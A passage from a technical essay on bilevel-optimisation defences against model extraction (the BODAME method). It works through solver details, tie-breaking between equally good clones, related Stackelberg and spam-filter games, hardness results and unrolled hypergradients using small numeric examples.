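The lower row of the equation rearranges to $(\tau B-A)y_1=c\,(c^\top y_2)/\varepsilon$. After the rescaling in step 3, this becomes the condition $(\tau B-A)p^*=c$. The upper row is $By_1=(\tau B-A)y_2$, and the two rows together give $p^{*\top}Bp^*=\varepsilon$, so the surrogate's budget constraint holds with equality. Choosing the largest real $\tau$ makes $\tau B-A$ positive semidefinite.

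In the two-parameter example, step 2 has four solutions, with $\tau$ equal to 1.025, $-0.347$ and the complex pair $0.461\pm0.174i$. The largest real value gives the change $(-0.42,-0.28)$. The negative value gives $(0.16,0.47)$, which does the least damage of any change that uses the whole budget, 0.17. Adachi and colleagues prove that no complex solution has a larger real part than the $\tau$ they need, so software can search for just the rightmost solution.

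The idea dates from 1989, when Gander, Golub and von Matt reduced the problem to an eigenvalue calculation. They found this method slower and less accurate than the usual search. Adachi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the eigenvalue software of the time. With modern software, the central calculation takes four lines of MATLAB.

Mori and colleagues give the running time as $O(M^3)$ for $M$ stored inputs, so doubling $M$ makes the calculation take about eight times as long. The eigenvalue problem has $2M$ rows, or 700 in the wine experiment, which a laptop can handle easily. With 100,000 stored inputs, the matrix $A$ alone would take up 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. Adachi and colleagues solved problems with up to ten million unknowns, but their matrices were mostly zeros. The wine kernel gives every pair of inputs a positive similarity, so the defender can't expect the same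 savings.

### When the calculation breaks down

The algorithm requires $B$ to be positive definite, which means that every change in the weights alters the answer to at least one constraint point. As the previous section explained, this needs at least $M$ constraint points, but having that many isn't always enough. If two stored wines had identical measurements, $B$ would be singular however many points the defender collected, because the defender could raise one wine's weight and lower the other's without changing any answer. Merging the two wines would solve this. It is worse if a change in the weights moves the clone without altering the answer to any constraint point, because the sampled damage then has no upper limit.

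Step 3 also fails if $c^\top y_2=0$, which specialists call the hard case. Suppose the attacker's factors are 1 and 0.4. This is a limiting case, because with a penalty a factor can only approach 1 as the attacker explores a feature more thoroughly. The clone now makes no error in the first parameter, so raising and lowering it do equal damage. The best changes are $(0.41,-0.29)$ and $(-0.41,-0.29)$, and both give damage of 0.68. At the correct value, $\tau=1$, the condition $(\tau B-A)p=c$ fixes the second entry of $p$ but not the first, and the algorithm returns $y_1=0$.

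Adachi and colleagues handle this by taking the smallest change that satisfies the condition, here $(0,-0.29)$, and moving along the undetermined direction until the change reaches the ellipsoid's surface. Mori and colleagues include this procedure and also suggest adding a little noise to the linear term to avoid the hard case, though this may miss the exact optimum.

Exact hard cases are rare, but the computation also loses numerical accuracy in near-hard cases because $y_1$ is tiny. Adachi and colleagues therefore switch procedures when the length of $y_1$ falls below a threshold of about $10^{-8}$, adjusted for the distance to the next eigenvalue.

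### Wines with shifted measurements

The wine test in the previous section used one surrogate, computed for noise with a mean of 0.5. Mori and colleagues varied this mean in another experiment on the same white wines. A larger mean moved the attacker's queries further from real wines.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Inputs stored by the true model and the surrogate, $M$ | 350 |
| Attacker's queries, $n$ | 300 |
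| Objective points, $m$ | 1,000 |
| Constraint points, $m'$ | 1,500 |
| Test wines | 500 |
| Fidelity budget, $\varepsilon$ | 0.1 |
| Attacker's penalty, $\lambda$ | 1 |
| Repetitions for each shift, with reshuffled data | 50 |

Both players used the same kernel. For comparison, Mori and colleagues also trained clones on the true model's answers, and on those answers rounded to whole numbers.

As the shift grew, the median error of the clones trained on the surrogate rose, while clones of the undefended model stayed accurate. The defence therefore worked best at large shifts. Rounding had almost no effect on the clones, and the surrogate's error stayed close to the true model's. These results agree with Theorems 1 and 2, in which the defence's success depends mainly on how the attacker's inputs differ from honest users' inputs.

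The comparison with rounding is informative because the two defences change honest users' answers by about the same amount. If the fractional parts of the scores are evenly spread, rounding changes an answer by a mean square of $1/12$, or about 0.083, close to the surrogate's budget of 0.1. But rounding errors, like random noise, mostly cancel in the attacker's fit. Mori's master's thesis, *Bilevel Optimization for Defense against Model Extraction*, notes that rounding and similar methods do not directly maximise the clone's loss on honest users' inputs. Still, rounding is a weak baseline, and the experiment includes no other defence.

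The undefended clones probably still worked despite the shift because it is small when measured by the kernel. Even with a mean shift of 0.5 in all eleven measurements, a query's similarity to the wine it came from averages about 0.98. The surrogate can give very different outputs for such similar inputs only if it has large positive and negative weights that nearly cancel on real wines. The optimisation problem allows this because it does not limit the size of the weights. Such a surrogate may be erratic for an honest user whose wine is unusual or whose instruments are slightly inaccurate.

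Errors in this experiment are measured against the wines' quality scores, but damage is measured against the true model. A large error still implies damage. For example, a clone with a mean squared error of 4 has a root-mean-square error of 2, while the true model, with a mean squared error of 1.377, has a root-mean-square error of about 1.17. Their predictions must therefore differ by at least 0.83 in root-mean-square terms, which means damage of at least 0.68. We can conclude less from a small error, because two equally accurate models can still make different predictions.

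The true model was also a poor predictor. About 45 per cent of the white wines in the public dataset have a score of 6, and always answering 6 gives a mean squared error of about 0.8. The experiment therefore tests whether the mechanism works, but few attackers would want the model it protects.

### How much depends on the assumed attacker

The solution is exact only for the attacker described by $T$, which depends on the attacker's kernel, penalty and queries. The fidelity constraint depends on none of these, so a wrong guess about the attacker doesn't make the service worse than the budget allows. However, honest users may get worse service in return for little protection.

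The two-parameter example shows what happens when the defender assumes the wrong penalty. The defender designs the surrogate for a penalty of 1, but the attacker uses a different penalty with the same queries.

| Attacker's actual penalty | Damage without a defence | Damage with the surrogate designed for penalty 1 | Damage with the best surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
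| 1 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The surrogate remains close to the best choice throughout, because every positive penalty shrinks the clone, so lower parameters are the right response. The predicted damage of 0.79 is much less reliable, because an attacker who drops the penalty suffers damage of only 0.25, equal to the budget, as Theorem 1 requires. A defender who doesn't know the exact penalty can therefore choose well but still badly overestimate the protection.

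The queries matter in a similar way. If the attacker explored the second feature more thoroughly than the first, so that the factors were 0.4 and 0.8, the same surrogate would do 0.77 damage out of a possible 0.79. But this example has no inputs that only the attacker sends. In the wine experiment, the defence grew stronger as the queries moved away from real wines, so an attacker who sent real wines would probably avoid much of its effect. The test with fresh queries kept the shift the same, so it did not measure this.

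Knowledge of the kernel is the least tested of the three. The formulation allows the attacker's kernel to differ from the defender's, but the defender must know the attacker's kernel, and the experiments used the same kernel for both. A different kernel can change both the size and the direction of the clone's errors. If the clone overestimated where the defender expected it to underestimate, the surrogate's change would partly correct the error, as in the last row of the table for the two-parameter example.

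### Other games with the same form

At least one earlier problem has almost the same mathematics. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) studies a learner that spreads a few known labels to similar unlabelled examples. The learner's predictions are linear in the known labels, so an attacker who maximises the squared error by altering those labels within a fixed distance also faces a trust-region subproblem. The attacker corresponds to BODAME's defender, and the distance limit corresponds to the fidelity budget.

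Later work solved a Stackelberg prediction game, in which a learner commits to a linear predictor and the followers, who know the predictor, then alter their own data to get the result they want. A wine producer might adjust reported measurements to obtain a higher score. Each follower minimises the squared distance between the prediction and the desired result, plus $\gamma$ times the squared change in the data.

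This follower's response also has a formula. If the predictor has weights $u$, the honest prediction is $s$ and the desired one is $z$, the prediction after manipulation is

$$\frac{s+\alpha z}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|u\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, a producer whose wine would score 5 on unaltered data and who wants an 8 gets 6.5. Larger weights make the predictor easier to manipulate, because a small change in the data moves the prediction further.

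Substituting this formula leaves the learner with a nonconvex problem that involves fractions. In 2020, Bishop and colleagues showed how to find its global optimum by solving a sequence of convex problems, typically several dozen. In *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021), Wang, Chen and colleagues reduced the sequence to a single convex problem and reported speeds up to 20,000 times higher. In *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022), Wang, Huang and colleagues then changed variables so that the learner minimises an ordinary sum of squares over the surface of a sphere.

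BODAME can also be written in this form. Its optimum lies on the surface of an ellipsoid, which a change of variables turns into a sphere. The function to minimise, the negative of the damage, is concave, whereas a sum of squares is convex. Adding a large enough multiple of the squared length makes the function convex, and this doesn't change which point is best because every point on the sphere has the same squared length.

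The newer solvers are fast, especially when most of the data are zeros. In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a problem with 30,000 features and 15,000 examples in which one entry in 10,000 was nonzero. The 2021 method took 342 seconds, a solver used in the 2022 paper took 1.3 seconds, and their own took 0.7 seconds. With 90,000 examples, the solver from the 2022 paper was faster, taking 2.8 seconds to their 9.0. A BODAME defender would gain less from these methods because kernel matrices have few zeros, although solvers that only multiply matrices by vectors could still avoid some of the cubic-time computation.

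The faster algorithms do not handle a wider range of followers. Wei and colleagues still assume squared losses and linear predictors, and leave highly nonlinear predictors to future work. In these games, as in BODAME's kernel case, the follower's response must be unique and have an exact formula.

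## When the attacker's best fit is not unique or cannot be found

The kernel attacker has a single best fit, which the defender can calculate from a formula. Other attackers may have many clones that fit the surrogate's answers equally well but behave differently on honest users' inputs. This often happens when the clone is a neural network with more parameters than the attacker has answers. The damage depends on which of these clones the attacker ends up with. If the training loss is also nonconvex, both players may be unable to find a best fit.

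### Breaking ties for or against the defender

Let $S(\theta)$ be the best-fit set, which contains every clone that reaches the lowest possible training loss on the surrogate $\theta$, and let $D(w)$ be the damage to the clone $w$. A surrogate's optimistic value is the damage when ties in this set go the defender's way, and its pessimistic value is the damage when they go against the defender:

$$D_{\text{opt}}(\theta)=\max_{w\in S(\theta)}D(w),\qquad D_{\text{pes}}(\theta)=\min_{w\in S(\theta)}D(w).$$

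The two values are equal if the best fit is unique. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, call these the two major approaches to a follower with several best responses. The leader in their paper minimises, so the maximum and the minimum are swapped.

Mori and colleagues write BODAME's middle line as $w^*(\theta)=\arg\min$ and do not specify which best fit to take if there are several. If the defender instead writes $w\in\arg\min$ and maximises over both $\theta$ and $w$, the problem becomes optimistic, because the optimiser can pick whichever best fit maximises the defender's objective.

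Modelling software can build in the same assumption. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents a Python package that converts a bilevel problem with a convex follower into an ordinary optimisation problem. The package replaces the follower's problem with the conditions that every best response satisfies, and one solver then chooses both players' variables. Zhu and Boedecker state that this breaks ties in the leader's favour. A defender who uses the package therefore assumes that, among clones that fit equally well, the attacker will choose the one that is best for the defender.

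### A diagonal line of queries

Suppose that each input has two features and the true model returns the first, $f(x)=x_1$. Honest users' inputs always have $x_2=0$, and the average of $x_1^2$ over them is 1. The attacker's queries always have $x_1=x_2$, and the average of $x_1^2$ over them is also 1. The defender serves $g(x)=x_1+Kx_2$, the attacker fits $h(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and all losses are squared error.

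Honest users get the true answer for every $K$, because their second feature is zero. When the attacker sends a query with both features equal to $t$, the surrogate returns $(1+K)t$ and the clone returns $(w_1+w_2)t$. Every clone with $w_1+w_2=1+K$ therefore fits perfectly. The attacker's data do not determine the damage, $(w_1-1)^2$. The table shows four perfect fits for $K=9$.

| Clone's weights | How the attacker might arrive at it | Damage |
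|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | Copying the surrogate exactly | 0 |
| (5, 5) | Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 16 |
| (9, 1) | Gradient descent from (4, −4) | 64 |
| (101, −91) | Gradient descent from (96, −96) | 10,000 |

Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. Starting from zero, it reaches (5, 5), which is also the perfect fit with the smallest norm (the smallest $w_1^2+w_2^2$). A very weak ridge penalty gives nearly the same clone. Without a defence ($K=0$), the smallest-norm clone is (0.5, 0.5) and has damage of 0.25, so almost all of the damage of 16 comes from the surrogate.

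Small changes can undo this result, so relying on it is risky even for a defender who expects ordinary training. If the attacker records the second feature in units a third of the size, its values triple, and the smallest-norm clone is equivalent to (1, 9), which suffers no damage. A single query off the diagonal makes (1, 9) the only perfect fit, as does one correct answer to an honest input, if the attacker can get it from another source.

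The pessimistic value is zero for every $K$, because the clone $(1,K)$ always fits perfectly. The optimistic value is infinite for every $K$, even when the defender serves the true model. Neither value gives the defender a reason to prefer one $K$ to another. The choice of $K$ matters only under a more specific assumption about how the attacker arrives at a clone.

### A surrogate that the attacker can copy

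The zero in this example is a case of a general limit. The pessimistic value is at most $\varepsilon$ if every surrogate belongs to the attacker's class of models and the losses meet the conditions of Theorem 1 ($l_a$ is zero only for equal answers, and $l_o=l_c$). An exact copy of any surrogate within the fidelity budget has zero training loss, so it is a best fit. Its damage equals the surrogate's own error, which is at most $\varepsilon$, and the pessimistic value is the smallest damage among all best fits. This argument does not depend on $P$, so the limit holds wherever the attacker's queries come from.

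Theorem 1 gives the same number but requires the attacker's queries to cover honest users' inputs. This assumption rules out harmful ties. If every perfect fit must match the surrogate on honest inputs, they all result in the same damage, and the optimistic value is also at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem's proof has a gap because equal supports still allow a tie, but the pessimistic limit holds even then.

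Theorem 2, where damage has no upper limit, is consistent with this result because its surrogate jumps at the edge of the attacker's interval and an $L$-Lipschitz clone cannot copy the jump. Ties still exist, but a large enough jump damages every tied clone.

For example, let $L=1$ and let the true model always output 0. Honest users' inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$, and the attacker's queries cover $[2,3]$, where the surrogate outputs $C$ instead of 0. Every best-fit clone equals $C$ on $[2,3]$, but outside that interval its output may rise or fall by up to 1 per unit of input.

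| Surrogate's output on [2, 3] | Pessimistic value | Damage if the clone stays flat | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 4 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 72.3 | 100 | 132.3 |

With $C=1$, the clone can fall from 1 at $x=2$ to 0 at $x=1$ and stay at 0, so it matches the surrogate on every input anyone sends. The pessimistic value is then zero, although the surrogate jumps. With $C=10$, the clone cannot fall fast enough, and the defender can count on damage of at least 72.3.

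A defender can therefore guarantee damage above the budget only if no available clone can match the surrogate on both players' inputs, or if the attacker's loss includes something besides the comparison of answers, such as a ridge penalty. The first condition may hold when the provider's model is much larger than the attacker's. If neither condition holds, any extra damage depends on which of several perfect fits the attacker's training reaches.

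### Spam filters trained for the worst tie

Researchers have built pessimistic bilevel models for classifiers, in which the leader trains a spam filter and the follower writes spam. Benfield and colleagues chose pessimism for their 2024 model because a spammer has no reason to help the filter. They assume the spammer sends the email that harms the filter most if several evade it equally well. They consider optimism more reasonable when the follower is a learner trained on data that someone has altered, since the learner has no hostile intent.

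BODAME's attacker fits neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic assumption. Although it is hostile to the provider, it trains its clone as any learner would, on altered data. Among the clones that fit those data equally well, it would prefer the one closest to the true model, but it can't identify that one without some of the true model's answers. The pessimistic value is therefore a lower limit on the damage the defence does to a perfectly trained clone, rather than a prediction of that damage.

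In Brückner and Scheffer's earlier pessimistic model, from 2011, the spammer's objective includes a penalty on the squared distance that the data move. Under their assumptions, the spammer then has only one best response. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, object that assuming uniqueness turns the problem into its optimistic variant and oversimplifies what an adversary can do.

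The 2024 model does have ties. Its spammer generates each feature of an email from a random number $z$ by the formula $(\tanh(\alpha(z-\beta))+1)/2$. When there is only one email, replacing the settings $(\alpha,\beta)$ with $(-\alpha,2z-\beta)$ gives the same output. For instance, with $z=0.5$, both $(2,0.3)$ and $(-2,0.7)$ give about 0.69. Benfield and colleagues use this to prove that best responses are not unique, but both settings produce the same email, so the filter's loss is the same.

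The ties in their 2025 filter, which limits how far the spammer can change each email, are harmless too. Different emails can tie when the filter gives them the same score, but the filter's loss depends on an email only through its score. Each email has its own limit, so a best response gives every email the lowest score its limit allows. All best responses therefore cause the same loss, and the optimistic and pessimistic values are equal.

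#### How they solve the problem

Let $\varphi(w)$ be the lowest loss that the spammer can reach against a filter with weights $w$. The spammer's best responses are all the choices with a loss of at most $\varphi(w)$. This definition holds even if the spammer's problem is not convex. Benfield and colleagues use it to derive equations that a solution must satisfy under regularity conditions. They search for a solution with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation to reduce the sum of squared errors. Their 2024 filter uses 1,000 words, which gives 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns.

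The 2025 models also need a condition ensuring that a limit affects the spammer only when the spammer has reached it. Benfield and colleagues impose this with the Fischer–Burmeister function, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}-a-b$, where $a$ measures how strongly the limit affects the solution and $b$ is the distance left before the limit. The function is zero exactly when neither $a$ nor $b$ is negative and at least one is zero.

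Points that are not solutions can also satisfy these equations. In the 2024 model, one equation sets the slope of the spammer's loss to zero. This removes the only term that would differ between the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, so the same points satisfy the equations under both.

#### Test results

Benfield and colleagues used dated emails and Amazon reviews, training each filter on the earliest 2,000 messages of a collection and testing it on later years. In the 2024 tests on email, the new filter was generally worse than an ordinary one up to 2001 but better later. From 2003 on, it beat Brückner and Scheffer's model every year with at least one of seven settings for the amount of generated spam. On fake reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's model was better in 2004–2006 for all seven settings, while the new filter was better for all seven in 2012–2014. The smallest amounts of generated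 spam, 5 or 7.5 per cent of the spam in the training set, worked best. The results also depended heavily on where the search started.

In the 2025 tests, with the best settings for each year, both the limited and the unlimited version beat the ordinary classifier in every year on both collections. A filter's owner would have to choose the settings before seeing that year's messages, so these results are probably too favourable. Limiting the spammer also made performance much more consistent across 100 random starting points, and this finding is more robust. The loosest of the three similarity thresholds tested, 0.9, had the worst median performance.

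Benfield and colleagues tested the regression model on predicting house prices and wine quality, with simulated sellers misreporting their data in a tenth of the test data. The model's error was lowest when its adversary could alter only one or two training examples. When the adversary could alter many more, the model was roughly as accurate as ordinary regression. The simulated sellers were bound by the same kind of similarity limit as the model's adversary, which gives the model an advantage.

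None of these experiments includes the same model with optimistic tie-breaking, so they do not show that pessimism caused the improvements. A more likely explanation is that the models accounted for altered data and the best settings kept the alterations modest.

### An objective that jumps

Even after deciding how to break ties, a defender may face an objective that is hard to optimise. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2023) repeats an example from 1987 in which the leader chooses $x$ to minimise $x^2+y^2$, and the follower chooses $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $xy$.

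| Leader's $x$ | Follower's best $y$ | Leader's objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 if optimistic, 1 if pessimistic |
| −0.01 | 1 | 1.0001 |

Both players' objectives are smooth and the follower's is convex, yet the leader's result jumps by 1 at $x=0$, and the leader cannot detect the jump from the slope on either side. An optimistic leader chooses $x=0$, where even a tiny error in the negative direction raises the objective by about 1. A pessimistic leader has no best choice, because small positive values of $x$ bring the objective as close to zero as desired but $x=0$ gives 1.

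Chen and colleagues prove that such jumps come from the best-response set. Suppose that set is always nonempty, closed and bounded. Then the leader's optimistic objective is continuous for every continuous leader's function if and only if the set changes continuously. Here the set jumps from $\{0\}$ to the whole interval and then to $\{1\}$.

Neural-network clones can have the same problem. A slight change in the surrogate, like a change in the attacker's sample, can switch the best fit between two clones that fit almost equally well and make the damage jump. A ridge penalty prevents this for linear and kernel clones, but a neural network's loss may still have several separate minima under a mild penalty.

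### When the follower learns too slowly

Chen and colleagues also construct a problem with no ties or jumps in which standard algorithms never move from their starting point. The follower adjusts a chain of variables that all start at zero. Its loss pulls the first variable towards a positive number and each later one towards its neighbour, so each gradient step changes at most one more variable. The leader's objective depends only on the second half of the chain.

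For an algorithm that takes 10 leader steps with 5 follower steps each, Chen and colleagues use a chain of 100 variables. The 50 follower steps are too few to affect the leader's gradient, so the leader stays at $x=0$, although the exact objective, $(x+1)^2/2$, is smallest at $x=-1$. The result covers a wide range of methods, including those that differentiate through the follower's training steps.

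This is a worst-case construction, because the length of the chain depends on the number of steps the algorithm will take. The slow learning behind it is realistic, since a network may fit some parts of its training data long before others. But the algorithm ignores parts of the clone that have not yet changed, which is a mistake only if the real attacker trains for longer than the defender assumed.

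Chen and colleagues also identify a class of problems that algorithms can handle, even with nonconvex losses and several minima. They require the follower's loss $G$ to satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

$$\|\nabla G(w)\|^2\ge2\mu\,(G(w)-\min G),\qquad \mu>0 .$$

The gradient of the follower's objective can then vanish only at a global minimum, so the follower can't get stuck at a worse point. Chen and colleagues cite work that connects this condition to neural-network training, which makes this result more relevant to clones than their worst-case chain. A simple algorithm needs roughly $1/\epsilon^2$ gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the slope of the leader's objective below $\epsilon$, about the same as for ordinary nonconvex problems.

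For a defender, however, the condition does not resolve ties between equally good fits. The diagonal example satisfies it with $\mu=4$, yet the damage can be any amount from zero upwards. Chen and colleagues also optimise the optimistic objective, and their guarantee needs further assumptions. One is that the condition still holds after a small multiple of the leader's objective is added to the follower's loss. In the diagonal example, even the smallest reward for damage would move the clone along the line of perfect fits without limit.

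### A tiny error with a large effect

Solvers for nonconvex problems usually accept solutions that violate a constraint by a very small amount. In *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem*, Beck, Bienstock and colleagues (2022) construct a problem in which such a violation can make the answer arbitrarily wrong.

In one instance of their problem, the leader picks two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each between 1 and 100, to maximise $a-2u+v$. The follower picks $u$ between 0 and $a$, $v$ between $-b$ and $b$, and a small number $s$. The follower's objective includes a penalty of $s(a+b-u-v)$. As long as $s$ is above zero, the follower avoids the penalty by setting $u=a$ and $v=b$, so the leader's objective equals $b-a$.

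A chain of constraints keeps $s$ above zero. The last variable in the chain is $s$, the first variable and $s$ must add up to one half, and each later variable must be at least the square of the one before it. With six variables, $s$ can be as small as about $2\times10^{-10}$ but not zero. A solver with a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ accepts $s=0$, which removes the penalty and makes the follower indifferent to $u$ and $v$.

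| Calculation | Leader's choice of $a$ and $b$ | Leader's calculated result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 and 100 | 99 |
| With tolerance, optimistic | 100 and 100 | 200 |
| With tolerance, pessimistic | 1 and 1 | −2 |

A leader who used either inexact answer against an exact follower would get 0. Widening the ranges for $a$ and $b$ can make the errors arbitrarily large, and so can a long enough chain, for any positive tolerance. This happens even though the exact problem has a unique solution and the follower has a unique best response to every choice. Beck and colleagues also show that in linear bilevel problems, by contrast, every nearly feasible solution is close to an exactly feasible one under mild conditions. They leave the case of convex followers open.

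This construction does not apply directly to neural-network clones, because BODAME's attacker trains without constraints. But small differences in training loss can also determine which clone the attacker should get, even when the attacker doesn't notice them. Suppose that one in a million queries in the diagonal example is $(1,0)$ instead of a point on the diagonal. Exact training then gives the clone $(1,9)$ and no damage. But the clone $(5,5)$ has a training loss of only 0.000016, so an attacker who stops once the loss is below 0.0001 may keep it and suffer damage of 16. A defender who assumed exact training would wrongly predict no damage.

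### How hard the general problem is

Bolte and colleagues study how badly a bilevel problem can behave when both players' objectives are polynomials. They first prove that the leader's objective, after the follower has responded, can be any semi-algebraic function, meaning any function whose graph consists of finitely many pieces defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. Such a function can have any finite number of jumps.

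In a simple case of Bolte and colleagues' method, the follower chooses $t$ to minimise $(1-tx)^2$ and the leader's objective is $1-tx$. When $x \neq 0$, the follower picks $t=1/x$ and the leader's objective is 0. When $x=0$, every $t$ is equally good for the follower and the leader's objective is 1. The follower's problem is convex, and all the tied responses give the leader the same result, so neither convexity nor a tie-breaking rule removes the jump at $x=0$. Bolte and colleagues show that convex followers can produce every piecewise polynomial in this way, and that their results have pessimistic counterparts.

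Bolte and colleagues' second answer concerns computing time. They prove that deciding whether a polynomial bilevel problem has a value below a given number is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. This puts it one level above NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly even if they are hard to find. Most complexity theorists believe that $\Sigma_2^p$-hard problems are strictly harder than those in NP. The result holds even for polynomials of degree five with every follower variable between 0 and 1.

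The proof uses a puzzle about sums. Given the numbers 2, 3 and 7, is there a whole number from 4 to 7 that is not the sum of any selection of them? Yes, because no selection adds up to 4. The leader proposes a number, and the follower looks for a selection that adds up to it. Confirming the leader's answer means ruling out every selection, which becomes very laborious with many numbers. Similarly, a defender who wants to confirm the damage from a surrogate must show that no other clone fits the defender's answers better than the surrogate does.

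Bolte and colleagues emphasise that these are worst-case results, and the constructions behind them do not resemble neural network training. Typical clones may be easier to predict, and the kernel case is easy. But the results suggest that no efficient method can solve every bilevel problem exactly, so a guarantee has to depend on some special property of the follower's training.

### An attacker with limited computing power

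Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* that the usual formulation is unsuitable when the follower's problem is nonconvex. The leader cannot evaluate an objective that depends on a global minimum nobody can find. A real follower also has limited computing power, so the leader should not plan for one who always finds that minimum. This argument applies directly to neural-network clones, because an attacker keeps whatever network training produces, even if a better fit exists.

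Some researchers instead let the follower accept any local minimum. Jiang and colleagues reply that nobody can list all the local minima of a complicated loss either, and that this change does not specify which one the follower will reach. They also question the common assumption that the minima move smoothly as the leader's choice changes. Suppose the follower's loss is $y^4-2y^2$ at $x=0$, with minima at $-1$ and $1$, and $y^2$ at $x=1$, with a single minimum at $0$. Somewhere between $x=0$ and $x=1$, a minimum must disappear or merge with another stationary point, and no sufficiently small change to the loss can prevent this.

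Jiang and colleagues therefore define the follower as an algorithm with a fixed starting point and step size. This specifies which solution the follower reaches, but the leader's objective can still jump. Suppose the follower's loss is $((y-x)^2-1)^2$, which has two equal minima at $x-1$ and $x+1$ and a hump between them at $x$. Gradient descent with small steps from $y=0$ ends at $-0.9$ when $x=0.1$ and at $0.9$ when $x=-0.1$, because the starting point is on opposite sides of the hump in the two cases.

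Jiang and colleagues average the objective over random choices near $x$ to give it usable slopes. As the random changes shrink, the averages approach the true values wherever the objective is continuous, but near a jump the average can be misleading. If the leader's result in this example is $y$ itself, the average at $x=0$ is zero, but the follower ends near $-1$ or 1 for almost every nearby choice. A defender serves only one surrogate, so it cannot rely on the average damage over several.

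In the paper's experiments, the method tuned the strength of a penalty in neural-network training and was faster and more stable than two competing algorithms. The test used a real network, but its follower uses a form of Newton's method, which needs information about the loss's second derivatives. An attacker training a large clone would more likely use stochastic gradient descent.

Mori and colleagues had already defined the attacker as an algorithm in their version for neural networks. The defender in that version knows every setting of the training run, so training leads to exactly one clone and there are no ties to break. The defender differentiates through the attacker's training steps (unrolling), which does not require finding a global minimum. But the predicted damage applies to that training run, and an attacker who starts from different parameters may reach a different clone.

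## Approximating the attacker by a few training steps

A defender facing a neural-network attacker can use unrolling, which simulates the attacker's training for a fixed number of steps, $T$, and calculates how each step depends on the surrogate. This works for any surrogate and clone whose outputs vary smoothly with their parameters.

### Differentiating through the attacker's training

Let $\Phi_t(w,\theta)$ be the clone's parameters after one gradient step from $w$ on the surrogate's answers to batch $t$. Mori and colleagues replace the attacker's optimum with $T$ such steps:

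$$\begin{aligned}
\max_\theta\quad & \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[l_o(f(X),h_{w^{(T)}}(X))\big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & w^{(0)}=w_0,\qquad w^{(t+1)}=\Phi_t(w^{(t)},\theta)\quad\text{for } t=0,\dots,T-1,\\
& \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[l_c(f(X),g_\theta(X))\big]\le\varepsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

The fidelity constraint stays the same. If the steps converge to the best fit as $T$ grows, the problem approaches the original one. Mori and colleagues point out that attackers often have few samples and stop after a few steps, so a small $T$ may also be realistic.

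To improve the surrogate, the defender needs the hypergradient, which is the derivative of the damage with respect to $\theta$, taken through the attacker's training. Let the matrix $Z^{(t)}$ hold the derivatives of the clone's parameters $w^{(t)}$ with respect to $\theta$. It starts at zero, because the attacker's initial parameters don't depend on the surrogate. The chain rule then gives

$$Z^{(t+1)}=\frac{\partial\Phi_t}{\partial w}\,Z^{(t)}+\frac{\partial\Phi_t}{\partial\theta}.$$

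The last term is the surrogate's direct effect on the current step, through the answers in that batch. The other term carries forward the surrogate's effect on all earlier steps. After $T$ steps, the hypergradient is $(Z^{(T)})^\top$ times the derivative of the damage with respect to the clone's parameters.

MISLEADER avoids this calculation by treating the clone as fixed while the surrogate changes. This works because the surrogate appears directly in MISLEADER's objective, but not in BODAME's.

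### How the number of steps changes the damage

Take the one-slope example again, with a true slope of 2 and a fidelity budget of 0.25. The clone starts with a slope of 0, and the attacker minimises half the squared error with a step size of 0.5. Each step is

$$\Phi(w,\theta)=w-0.5(w-\theta)=0.5w+0.5\theta,$$

so the clone moves halfway to the surrogate. After $T$ steps its slope is $\theta(1-0.5^T)$. The recursion becomes $Z^{(t+1)}=0.5Z^{(t)}+0.5$, which gives the matching derivative, $1-0.5^T$.

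| Attacker's steps | Damage without a defence | Damage at $\theta=1.5$ | Damage at $\theta=2.5$ | Derivative of the damage at $\theta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5625 | 0.5625 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.473 | 0.035 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 0.000004 | 0.251 | 0.248 | −0.004 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Stopping after one step halves the clone's slope, as the ridge penalty did earlier, so the damage is the same. The unfinished fit leaves an error that the surrogate can increase. With longer training, this error disappears and the damage falls to the budget, as Theorem 1 requires.

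A defender who assumes the attacker takes one training step would predict that the attacker suffers damage of 1.5625, but an attacker who trains to the end suffers only 0.25. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes the same problem, called truncation bias, in the training of learned optimisers. Short unrolls change the shape of the leader's objective and may move its optimum. In this example, a slope of 1.5 is the best choice against an attacker who takes one or three steps, but slopes of 1.5 and 2.5 are equally good against one who trains to the end.

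The last column shows another difficulty. The true model is the natural starting point for the defender's search because it satisfies the fidelity constraint. But if an undefended attacker copies it perfectly, the damage there is zero, its lowest possible value, so the hypergradient is also zero and a defender who follows it never leaves the starting point.

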